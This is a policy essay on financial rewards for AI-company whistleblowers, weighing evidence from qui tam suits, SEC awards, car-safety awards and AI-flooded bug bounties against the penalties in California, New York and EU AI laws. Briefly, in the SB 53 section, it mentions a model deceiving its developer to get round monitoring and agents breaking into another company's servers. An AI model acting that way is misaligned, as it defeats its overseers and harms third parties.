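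The four cases together saved an estimated $18.9 billion and produced $1.9 billion in settlements. Leder-Luis estimates that all health care qui tam suits cost the government less than $108.5 million in 2018. The ratio of savings to settlements, about ten to one, depends heavily on the first case. The other three saved about $1.5 billion, against settlements of just under $1 billion. Medicare also changed the formula for the extra payments in 2003, soon after the main suit, which may explain part of the fall in spending. Leder-Luis's estimate of total savings drops to $5.6 billion if he assumes that spending would have stayed flat without the suits instead of continuing to rise.

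Medicare's spending can rise even after a successful suit, as it did with Botox. Regulators approved the drug for migraines about two months after its maker settled claims that it had promoted it for headaches, so much of what the whistleblowers had reported was now allowed. Leder-Luis also chose from the largest successful suits, so we can't infer much about a typical suit from his results, and he did not try to estimate what would have happened if the False Claims Act had offered no rewards. Still, even his lower figure is nearly three times the settlements, so these suits probably more than paid for themselves.

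### What whistleblowers say about their motives

Most whistleblowers do not mention rewards, though one might expect them to if rewards work. Beri and Baker picked 30 people at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers and collected details about each from interviews and news reports. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, 33 percent a grudge and 27 percent a financial motive, and many had more than one. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases where the record was unclear.

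Few of the 30 had any prospect of a reward, so these figures are weak evidence that one would make little difference. Beri and Baker count only four who used a legal process that could have paid them. One of them, the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, sought compensation for retaliation, so only three sought a reward for their information. All three used the False Claims Act, and two succeeded.

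A more basic limit is that the sample contains nobody who stayed silent. Imagine 100 employees who each learn that their company has skipped a safety test. Five would report it out of conscience whatever the consequences, and another 20 would report it for a large enough award. Without an award, only the five come forward. A researcher who interviewed them would find that all five had acted on principle, and would learn nothing about the other 20.

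Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem and try to reduce it by noting what was known about colleagues who kept quiet. They also point out that fame distorts the sample. For example, only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but whistleblowers who stay anonymous are unlikely to appear on lists of famous ones. Because the lists favour people whose reports had some effect, the sample also can't show what separates a successful report from one that nobody acted on.

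The relators whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed are a better test, because all of them were eligible for a reward and received one. The median award was $3 million after tax and legal fees, but all 26 relators said the money had not motivated them to take part in the suit. Eleven cited integrity, seven protecting the public, seven justice, and five the fear of being blamed if the fraud came out. One said she might not have been so brave if the drug had been a nappy rash cream, but this one "kind of scared" her.

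Kesselheim and colleagues warn that people seldom tell an interviewer they did it for the money. Memories also change over several years. But the relators' answers are more believable because only six of them had set out to file a qui tam suit. The others came to it after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because friends or relatives encouraged them. Since they had not been looking for a reward, it is unlikely to have prompted their first complaint.

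A reward may have made a suit possible even if the whistleblower truthfully says she never cared about the money. Leder-Luis treats filing as a joint decision by the whistleblower and her lawyer, who often works for a share of the award and so will take the case only if the expected payment covers the cost. For AI insiders who can't afford years of legal fees, the reward's effect on whether a lawyer will represent them could matter more than any effect on their own motives.

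### Could payment crowd out conscience?

Some critics fear that rewards could discourage people who would have reported without being paid. Economists call this crowding out. An employee who sees reporting as a duty may start to see it as a transaction once a reward is offered, and decide that the reward is too small. She may also worry that colleagues will think she did it for the money. If most whistleblowers act on principle, a reward scheme could in theory lose more reports from them than it gains from everyone else.

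Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether paying people puts some of them off reporting, according to Beri and Baker's account of Wallmeier's review. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh this risk. The court decisions that Dey and colleagues studied partly support that conclusion, since larger rewards brought more suits. But every potential relator in that study could already earn a reward, so comparing larger and smaller rewards can't show whether offering any payment at all puts some people off.

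Crowding out is a serious concern at AI companies because many employees joined them for reasons other than pay. The danger is probably greatest with small awards, which could make a report look mercenary without covering much of what the employee stands to lose. Making payment optional can partly avoid this. The SEC pays only people who apply for an award, so an employee who doesn't want the money can send a tip without applying. That protects her own sense of why she acted, although a company's lawyers can still suggest that she was hoping for an award.

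### Britain's objections and its partial change of course

Britain's financial regulators made the best-known official case against rewards. In 2014, after a parliamentary commission on banking asked them to look at the American programs, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority advised Parliament not to copy those programs. They had found no evidence that payment increased the number or quality of reports. They thought rewards would benefit only a few people and be costly to run. They also expected rewards to weaken companies' own reporting channels, tempt people to make malicious reports or let wrongdoing grow, and damage the credibility of witnesses who stood to gain from a conviction.

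The regulators had little evidence in 2014. Most of the research on deterrence came later, as did the work of Dey and colleagues. The SEC's program was then three years old, and by its 2016 report to Congress it had paid only 34 people, as Call and colleagues note. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd later surveyed the research on how much information rewards produce, how well they deter wrongdoing and what they cost to run, and described the evidence as "rather encouraging".

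Of the fears about rewards, the one with the least support is that they lead employees to skip internal reporting. More than half of the employee relators whose court papers Dey and colleagues could obtain had told their company before they sued. That share did not fall when rewards rose, and the estimate makes a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely. Eighteen of the 22 company insiders whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed had also tried to fix the problem internally first. Neither study covers people who complained internally and went no further, so rewards might still affect them. Wiedman and Zhu found signs that the SEC program strengthened internal reporting. After it began, companies reported fewer weaknesses in their compliance systems, including ethics hotlines, perhaps because managers wanted to hear about problems before the SEC did.

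The regulators were right that few people benefit, since even the SEC rewards only a tiny share of those who send it tips. A scheme meant to compensate whistleblowers for their suffering therefore fails nearly all of them, but rewards can still succeed in uncovering and deterring fraud if they produce a few dozen good cases.

Britain has since accepted part of the argument. In November 2025 its tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, began offering informants 15 to 30 percent of the extra tax it collects because of their information, as long as it collects at least £1.5 million. These percentages are similar to the American ones. The choice to start with tax is significant because the authority can work out exactly how much a tip has brought in.

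### How much of this applies to AI

Dyck and colleagues found that employees are unusually good at exposing wrongdoing because they learn about it through their normal work, while lawyers and securities regulators have to search for it. This finding is the most likely to carry over to AI companies. Employees' advantage should be even larger there, because outsiders can't see the companies' test records.

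It is much less certain that AI employees would respond to money as whistleblowers did under the False Claims Act. Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower who sued under the Act could expect about $140,000, allowing for the high chance of getting nothing. That was nearly three years' pay for a typical employee of a listed company, and most of the employees who sued were junior. Daniel Kokotajlo's equity in OpenAI was worth roughly 12 to 14 times the expected award. Dey and colleagues doubted that such rewards were large enough to persuade senior managers, and well-paid AI researchers are in a similar position. Awards for these researchers might need to be far larger to have the same modest effect on filings, and no study has tested awards of that size on people with so much to lose.

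Their estimate of what whistleblowing costs may also be too low for AI. They put the long-term loss of income at about $6,500 a year, based on the typical income in each whistleblower's neighbourhood, so someone who took a worse job but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. Relators in health care could also find another hospital or clinic to work for, whereas an AI researcher has only a few frontier developers to choose from. The drug company insiders are a more worrying comparison, because only two of the 22 still worked in that industry after their cases settled.

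The evidence on deterrence is even harder to apply to AI safety. Every estimate of deterrence relies on a number that fraud distorts, such as an accrual or a Medicare payment. If a developer skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, there is no loss to measure and no public record from which a researcher could estimate how many tests it should have run. A regulator could create such a record by checking a random sample of companies' test records before and after it introduced a reward. Without similar data, nobody would know whether the scheme was working.

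AI developers might also respond to rewards differently from other companies. A hospital has to send Medicare a bill to get paid, and a listed company has to publish accounts, so neither can avoid creating the evidence that a whistleblower would use. An AI developer with no legal duty to run a test can avoid a damaging result by not running it, or by keeping no record of it. If rewards led developers to do this, tips would fall while the models became less safe, and a regulator who counted only tips would think the scheme had succeeded.

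## False, opportunistic and low-quality reports

Critics of rewards worry most that people will invent accusations for money, but known cases are rare. FREE Policy Briefs, published by a network of economists, mentions only a few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reporting, and an article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that false reports have not been a major problem in the United States. Both rely on the same 2017 review by Nyreröd and Spagnolo, so they count as one piece of evidence. The review could count only lies that had been exposed, and an agency that drops a tip seldom learns whether the sender lied or made a mistake.

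Fabricated reports are likely to be rare because the SEC program and the False Claims Act pay only after a case succeeds. A liar would have to fool investigators and the company's lawyers, often for years. It is much easier to send many weak reports and hope that one of them pays.

### Mass filing at the SEC

Two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 whistleblower tips the SEC received in fiscal 2024, as the SEC confirmed in its next annual report. The same two sent nearly 7,000 of the 18,354 tips in fiscal 2023, according to Law360, and about 12,000 tips in fiscal 2025.

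Excluding tips from two people, the SEC received about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. Those two people therefore account for the entire 36 percent rise in the published total in 2024. In 2025 the published total rose by only 8 percent, even though tips from everyone else rose by about a third.

The SEC did not explain in its 2025 report what the two people who sent 14,000 tips alleged, or whether any of it was useful. Staff who know the senders can probably sort their tips quickly, so the pair may have distorted the statistics more than they disrupted investigations. An agency would have a harder time if as many tips arrived under thousands of different names.

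### Serial relators and stretched laws

Qui tam suits also have serial filers, although a suit costs far more to prepare than a tip. David Engstrom, a law professor, told Stanford Law School that "professional" relators, outsiders who file one suit after another, accounted for nearly a fifth of filings. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom, 2012), a study of more than 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011, found that repeat relators won less often than people who sued once but recovered much more when they won. A ban on serial filers would have cost the government some large recoveries.

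Companies that sued their competitors often won but recovered little, according to *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (2012), a blog post about the same study. Engstrom suggested that these companies might be suing as part of a broader business dispute. If so, they had less reason to care how much the government got back.

A suit that the Justice Department declines to join is not necessarily a bad one. Leder-Luis found that most of the later growth in health care suits came from cases that recovered nothing, but Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, found that the department's decisions depended partly on its own resources and on who the defendant was, as well as on the merits. The relators against Janssen and CVS Caremark won their judgments after the department had declined to join them. Dismissals at the government's request are a narrower measure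 of bad suits, with only about 25 in 2025, but Brook Jackson's case shows that the department may also seek a dismissal for policy reasons.

Critics also accuse relators of turning technical breaches into fraud cases. *Private Enforcement's Pathways* (Engstrom 2014) examined some 6,000 suits and rejected the claim that their growth was an inefficient "gold rush". But it found support for the concern that relators exploit ambiguous rules in industry-wide suits that public prosecutors would have turned down. In health care, for example, relators have used the False Claims Act to enforce anti-kickback laws, although Congress gave private people no right to sue under them. AI rules will be new and vague at first, so relators would have plenty of ambiguity to exploit.

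### Machine-written bug reports

Bug bounties have had the worst problem with bad reports, because AI lets people write them with almost no effort. When the database company Turso ended its bounty in May 2026, it complained that a worthless report took perhaps a minute to generate but took Turso hours to deal with, according to IT Brew.

The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder describes the case in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) and earlier posts. From 2019, the project's bounty paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The share of reports that identified a real vulnerability fell from more than 15 percent in earlier years to less than 5 percent in 2025, so the team had to check more than 20 reports to find one. Stenberg stopped all payments at the end of January 2026.

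In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 percent of them were confirmed vulnerabilities. By October, he found that invented reports were practically gone, even though all of the hundreds of recent submissions had involved AI (*ignore the slop*, 2026).

Ending the bounty may not have been the main cause, because AI tools were also improving during those months. The bounties for Ruby, Node and Rails kept paying through 2025 without a similar flood. But Google's experience suggests that payment still attracts invalid reports. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty, and said that automated submissions were growing and that the vast majority were invalid (Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).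 Testers who wrote to curl that month had the same AI tools, but curl paid nothing and received few invented reports.

Other programs changed in 2026 as well:

- Bugcrowd, the platform OpenAI uses, saw submissions more than quadruple during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.
- HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for flaws in open-source software. Node.js then had to suspend its own rewards.
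- The software company Nextcloud suspended payments in April.
- Apple limited how many reports each researcher could submit, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug Bounty Program After AI Floods It With Fake Bugs*.

The average report did not get worse on HackerOne, where submissions rose by 76 percent in the year to March and about 25 percent were still valid, according to AI Directory. Companies therefore received more invalid reports, but also more reports of real flaws that they had to repair. HackerOne said it paused the shared fund because the discovery of flaws was outpacing their repair, Slashdot reported.

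Even accurate reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. On 5 November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email (Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The team judged that five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Only one report had the problem completely wrong. Because the scanner was poor at telling which of the mistakes it found were vulnerabilities, the team had to read all 45 reports to find the five.

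The curl team now asks testers to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where volunteers can help assess them (Stenberg 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). An AI regulator could rarely do the same with an insider's tip, because the tip might contain trade secrets or reveal who sent it.

### Delay, complicity, collusion and threats

People can also exploit a reward scheme by delaying a true report. Most awards are a share of the sanction, so a whistleblower may gain by letting the harm continue. If a fraud adds $10 million a year to the eventual sanction, waiting two years could add $2 million to $6 million to an SEC award.

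Delay is the SEC's most common reason for reducing an award. Employees may wait out of greed, but also because they are frightened or hope their managers will fix the problem. In Beri and Baker's study, at least 67 percent of whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, though few of them had a reward to wait for. Waiting is also risky because a colleague may report first.

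Between 20 and 33 percent of the same whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. Excluding them from rewards would lose a lot of evidence, since participants often know the most. But paying them in full could tempt an employee to help plan a breach and then report it, so the SEC and the courts can lower a participant's share.

Rewards have had little visible effect on internal reporting so far, but very large ones might discourage it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) describes a model in which an employee who warns her company in time to prevent a crime loses the chance of a reward. When the reward exceeds a certain amount, most employees stop giving that warning. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes another model, in which managers expect this and stop telling their staff about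 safety defects. Nobody has shown that either effect occurs at AI companies, but awards large enough to offset a researcher's equity might be large enough to cause them.

Collusion is mainly a danger in qui tam suits, where a relator and a company can agree on a cheap settlement that releases the company from much larger claims, at the government's expense. Engstrom found that the Justice Department's decisions about which suits to join depended partly on whether court rulings threatened its power to stop such deals, but he did not find that collusion was common.

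An employee could also demand money from her company in return for not reporting it. It is hard to know how often this happens, because both sides would want to hide the payment. The law makes such a bargain risky. A relator can't drop her suit without the written consent of the court and the Attorney General, and a company that pays someone not to contact the SEC would probably violate the agency's rule against impeding reports.

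### Why a false report's chance of success matters most

In *Optimizing Whistleblowing*, Rodrigues (2022) argues that legislators and scholars have overlooked the question of how many meritless claims a scheme should tolerate. The answer depends less on how many false reports arrive than on how often they lead to a fine.

Let F be the fine for breaking a rule, a the chance that a guilty company is fined, and b the chance that an innocent one is. A company that gains g from a breach expects to be left with g − aF. A company that complies gains nothing and still expects to lose bF, because a false report against it might succeed. If the company cares only about money, it will comply when −bF is greater than g − aF, which means when

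g < F(a − b).

Suppose the fine is $100 million.

| Chance of a fine if guilty (a) | Chance of a fine if innocent (b) | Breaches deterred are worth up to |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | $28 million |
| 30% | 15% | $15 million |
| 20% | 2% | $18 million |
| 45% | 7% | $38 million |

A company has less reason to obey a rule if it may be fined anyway. If a company that breaks the rule has a 30 percent chance of being fined, raising the chance of fining a company that obeys it from 2 to 15 percent nearly halves the largest gain from violation that the fine can deter.

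Five convincing false reports weaken deterrence far more than a thousand implausible ones. If each of the five has a 3.2 percent chance of success, together they raise b by about 15 percentage points. A thousand that each have a 0.002 percent chance raise it by only about 2.

The hopeless reports do harm by taking up investigators' time. In the third row of the table, staff are so busy with them that they miss some true reports, and a falls from 30 to 20 percent. This is nearly as harmful as the rise in b in the second row, although innocent companies are no more likely to be fined than before.

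The last row shows that a reward can improve deterrence even if it leads to more mistaken fines, as long as it catches many more guilty companies. However, an innocent company's expected loss rises from $2 million to $7 million, which is unfair to careful developers and might lead some of them to abandon useful work.

Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021), in *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud*, use a fuller model to reach a related conclusion, that rewards work only if courts are accurate enough and the penalties for fraudulent reports are heavy enough. Where retaliation is severe, both the rewards and the penalties need to be larger. AI insiders seem to face severe retaliation, but a heavy penalty could also deter an honest engineer who is only 80 percent sure of what she saw, so it would have to apply only to deliberate lies.

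### Which filters work

The easiest filter is to require a sworn statement. SEC whistleblowers declare under penalty of perjury that their information is true to the best of their knowledge. This may deter liars, but it doesn't stop people who are sincerely wrong, and it works only if someone might check. According to LWN, when curl required testers to declare whether they had used AI, they admitted it in three or four reports and then stopped.

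Lawyers screen reports more thoroughly, because a lawyer who is paid only if the client wins has reason to reject weak cases. The SEC received an average of 49 tips every working day in 2021, and Platt (2023) argues in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* that it has in effect handed the sorting of tips to private lawyers. According to his summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022), which covers all successful whistleblowers up to 2020, those with lawyers won twice as many SEC awards as those without and received five times as much money. One firm's clients received a fifth of the total, and clients of former SEC lawyers received about a quarter.

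Platt sees favouritism and a lack of accountability in these figures, but they could also mean that good lawyers choose good cases. Engstrom's results for qui tam suits are more encouraging. Firms that specialised in these suits won more often and exposed larger frauds, though they may also have had their pick of clients. We can't tell from either study how many good tips failed because the sender couldn't find a well-connected lawyer.

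Screening by lawyers is also expensive. They typically charge 30 to 40 percent of the award plus costs, and Platt estimates that they and other intermediaries had taken as much as $300 million by 2020. A 40 percent fee would cut the engineer's possible $12 million SEC award to $7.2 million. She would then need a 28 percent chance of winning, instead of 17 percent, to justify losing $2 million in equity.

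The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards. This rule does not stop someone who sends thousands of tips and never applies for an award. Bans also depend on knowing who people are. Stenberg found that a banned tester could open a new account the next day. An agency can ask for proof of identity, but that may scare off insiders unless it lets a lawyer vouch for them, as the SEC does.

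Minimum sanctions, such as the SEC's $1 million, keep small cases from earning awards but do not keep out bad tips, because few senders can predict the sanction. A minimum standard of proof works better. Google now wants short reports with a reproducer, a file or set of steps that triggers the flaw, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. heise online's *Due to AI* reported that Nextcloud accepts only flaws that the tester has checked by hand and can prove with screenshots. Stenberg says that AI can now write a reproducer after a prompt or two, but staff can still run it to see whether the flaw is real. Reports about people's conduct, such as managers cancelling a test in a meeting, cannot be checked with a reproducer.

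A deposit would make careless reports costly. Suppose someone sends machine-written reports that each have a 1 percent chance of earning $500. Each is worth $5 on average, which is good pay for a minute's work. If each report required a $20 deposit, refunded only if the report was valid, the sender would lose about $15 per report on average. A careful tester who is right half the time would still average $240 per report. But Stenberg rejected an entry fee for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with real findings would stay away. A deposit would make even less sense for an insider, who already risks her job by reporting.

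Reputation scores let staff read reports from reliable testers first. HackerOne's scores were not enough to protect curl from low-quality reports, and such scores suit people who report often. An employee of an AI company may send only one report, which would start at the bottom of the list even if it contained the most important evidence.

### Why AI reports are harder to judge

All of these filters depend on someone finding out whether a report was right. An investigator can usually settle whether a hospital billed for a scan it never performed. Experts may still disagree about whether a model is dangerous after seeing all the evidence, as the government and Anthropic did over the jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5. Such disagreement lets some guilty companies escape fines and exposes some innocent ones to them. If this disagreement reduced a to 20 percent and raised b to 10 percent,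 a $100 million fine would deter only breaches worth less than $10 million.

Google avoids part of this problem by excluding jailbreaks and alignment issues (where a model's aims differ from its developer's) from its AI bounty. According to SecurityWeek, Google does not think a bounty is the right format for reporting them. A safety regulator could not exclude them so easily, because they include some of the dangers it would most want to hear about.

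Few officials can assess reports of AI safety violations. They would need help from outside experts, many of whom have worked for the accused company or one of its few competitors. Few lawyers could tell a serious test failure from a routine one, so they would screen reports less well than they do in fraud cases. AI also makes it easy to forge chat messages or test logs. An agency could check these against the company's records only if it had the power to demand those records before anyone deleted them.

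Withholding awards does little to deter people who profit from reports in other ways. Short-sellers, who make money when a share price falls, already send tips to the SEC. Platt recounts a 2022 Bloomberg report that one of them, Carson Block, received a $14 million award although SEC staff thought he did not qualify. A rival AI developer could gain more from delaying a competitor's launch than from any award. The Amazon researchers' report led to the suspension of Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. There is no sign that they acted in bad faith, but a dishonest rival could report a competitor in the hope of causing a similar delay.

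Foreign governments might want reports about frontier developers, which would contain details of unreleased models and weak safeguards and the names of unhappy employees. The agency and the whistleblowers' lawyers would have to protect these reports from spies. Platt writes that several former SEC officials who now represent whistleblowers have acknowledged using their contacts to learn about confidential investigations, and even to see the SEC's files. An AI agency could not safely allow that. But more secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the agency was ignoring good tips.

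## Which AI safety failures could trigger a payment, and how large it would be

Agency award programs and qui tam suits calculate most rewards in the same way:

award = share × sanction collected.

If whistleblower awards are a share of the penalty, an insider earns nothing when the company has broken no law, however dangerous its conduct. An AI insider's award would therefore depend on what the law forbids and how large the penalties are. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover frontier models. None of these laws provides for whistleblower awards, but legislators could add a share like the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, and the maximum penalties would then limit the size of an award.

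### Three laws and their penalties

The penalties in California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, apply to large frontier developers. These developers had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), they must publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

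The penalty for each violation is up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so an insider could not continue the case alone, the way a relator can.

The duty to follow the framework matters most for the engineer whose managers skipped the biological-weapons tests. She could get nothing from the SEC unless the company had misled investors, or under the False Claims Act unless it had federal customers. The company violates SB 53 if its framework promised those tests and it did not run them. But the company writes its own framework, and if it promised only to assess biological risks "as appropriate", her logs might not prove a violation.

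The duty to report incidents is narrow. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In an incident like the one at Hugging Face, agents might break into another company's servers without hurting anyone or deceiving their developer, and the developer might not have to report it.

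SB 53's new protection from retaliation covers only frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by two whistleblower lawyers, objects that the law leaves most AI company workers unprotected because it applies only to frontier companies. An older California law still protects other employees who report any legal violation, including a violation of SB 53. While considering the bill, the California Legislature removed the new protection for contractors and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

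New York weakened its law in similar ways. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes most of the same duties as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments also removed whistleblower protections and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have let the state punish a dangerous release even if the developer had fully complied with its own framework.

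Both state laws have two further weaknesses as a basis for rewards. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so an equally dangerous model trained with less computing power could fall below the threshold. Congress could also override the laws, and the White House was urging it to do so in March 2026.

The EU AI Act is tougher. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the provider has promised to. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking these rules, supplying misleading information or refusing to let officials evaluate a model. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion, according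 to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

The EU already has a channel for such reports. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened it in November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Whistleblowers can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Their legal protection began only in August 2026, when the Commission also gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

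The table applies the SEC's percentages to the maximum sanction under each law. The last column gives the largest loss worth risking for a one in five chance of the highest award.

| Law | Maximum sanction | Award at 10–30% | Loss it could offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, each violation | $1 million | $100,000–$300,000 | $60,000 |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $300,000–$900,000 | $180,000 |
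| EU, turnover of €500 million or less | €15 million | €1.5–4.5 million | €900,000 |
| EU, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €30–90 million | €18 million |

### Dangers that break no law

Some whistleblower laws protect only reports of legal violations, while others also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a rule. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, Illinois gives the broader protection to all employees, and a federal law gives similar protection to government staff.

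SB 53 falls between the two. It protects safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger", but only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways: a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides extremely effective help with conventional explosives, which are not on the list even though a terrorist could use the model to kill hundreds of people.

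*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends protecting people who report a danger to the public, however the harm might occur. This broad standard makes sense for protection because AI is changing faster than the law, and because a court can reinstate a worker without finding that her employer broke a safety rule.

The broader test does not help when the award is a percentage of a penalty. Suppose a developer runs every test in its framework and finds that, with a little jailbreaking, its new model can help someone make a biological weapon. It publishes an accurate summary and releases the model anyway, which the framework does not forbid. An employee who reports this to California's attorney general may be protected from dismissal, but the state has no violation to punish, so there would be no penalty from which to pay a 30 percent award.

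A legislature could instead pay a fixed sum for reports of danger. Someone would then have to decide which dangers deserved payment without being able to rely on a broken rule. The dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak showed how much a government and a developer can disagree on that question. It may be more workable to turn the clearest dangers into violations, for example by forbidding the release of a model that fails a specified test.

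Neither state law covers the hospital that keeps using a system it knows misses tumours, because the hospital has not trained a frontier model. Its staff would have to look for a violation of another law, such as the Medicare billing rules.

### What car safety offers as a precedent

The existing scheme closest to a reward for AI safety reports covers cars. In 2015 Congress allowed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to pay employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers who report serious safety problems. If the sanctions collected exceed $1 million, the award is 10 to 30 percent of them.

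The agency made its first award in November 2021 to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea. In 2016 he had reported that the company was not properly dealing with engines that could fail on the road. Hyundai fired him, accusing him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties of $210 million over what the agency considered late recalls and incomplete information about the defects. They paid $81 million of this in cash, had to spend part of the rest on safety improvements, and would owe the remainder only if they broke the agreement. Because Kim's award was based on the cash alone, his 30 percent share came to more than $24 million instead of $63 million.

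US law requires carmakers to tell NHTSA promptly about safety defects and to recall the affected vehicles, so being late is itself a violation. Kim did not have to show that Hyundai had also deceived investors or overcharged the government. The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is more than $100 million. If the same award percentages applied to SB 53, an employee of an AI company with equally good evidence of one violation could earn at most $300,000, about one eightieth of Kim's award.

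AI law has no real equivalent of a recall. SB 53 requires a developer to report some incidents and keep its own promises, but it doesn't require the developer to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Car defects also leave evidence outside the company, such as repair bills, customer complaints and crashes, which investigators can compare with an insider's account. If an AI developer skips a test for biological-weapons risks, there may be no outside evidence until someone misuses the model.

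Kim's case shows that a regulator can pay a large reward for safety information when the law sets a clear duty and a heavy penalty. It also shows that the process can be slow, since he waited five years for the money.

### How large the sanction must be

An award of $300,000, the largest from a single violation of SB 53, is generous by most standards but not compared with pay at a frontier developer. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. The largest award would replace about six and a half months of that pay, and the smallest about two months.

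The maximum penalty for one violation of California's law is exactly $1 million, so an employee who reported one violation would get nothing under the SEC's threshold of more than $1 million. The attorney general could pass the threshold by proving two violations, but the law has no rule for counting them. If managers skip the same test for three models, a court might find one violation or three.

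We can work out how large a sanction would need to be. Let C be the reporter's loss, p the chance that she receives an award, s her share and F the sanction collected. Her expected award is p × s × F. Reporting pays, in purely financial terms, when that exceeds her loss, which means when

F > C/(p × s).

An employee might lose $2 million by reporting a violation, roughly what Daniel Kokotajlo's equity was worth. If she has a 20 percent chance of receiving 30 percent of the sanction, her expected reward exceeds that loss only when the sanction is more than about $33 million ($2 million ÷ 0.06). That is 33 times California's maximum for one violation.

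| Loss | Chance of an award | Share | Sanction must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $557,000 (a year's median pay) | 20% | 30% | $9.3 million |
| $2 million | 20% | 30% | $33 million |
| $2 million | 20% | 10% | $100 million |
| $2 million | 5% | 30% | $133 million |
| $10 million | 20% | 30% | $167 million |

Some researchers could lose far more. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone who gave up that much would need a sanction of about $1.7 billion, which the EU could impose only on a company with turnover of more than $55 billion.

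The chance of an award depends heavily on whether the authorities have enough staff to follow up a report. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the EU's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a shortage of investigators reduced that chance from 20 to 5 percent, the sanction needed to offset a $2 million loss would quadruple. Hiring investigators could therefore raise the expected award as much as a large increase in fines would.

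The formula treats the loss as certain, but some employers don't retaliate. In Beri and Baker's sample of well-known whistleblowers, about 60 percent faced retaliation. If the engineer thinks she has a 60 percent chance of losing her $2 million, her expected loss is $1.2 million and the sanction need only exceed $20 million. Better protection would lower that threshold further. Ganz and Koch want the law to state explicitly that a worker who wins a retaliation case can recover lost equity. If the engineer could count on recovering half of hers, the threshold would fall to $10 million.

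Delay works in the opposite direction. A person who needs money now values a payment in five years at less than its face value. If r is the yearly rate at which she discounts future money and t is the number of years she waits, the condition becomes

F > C(1 + r)^t/(p × s).

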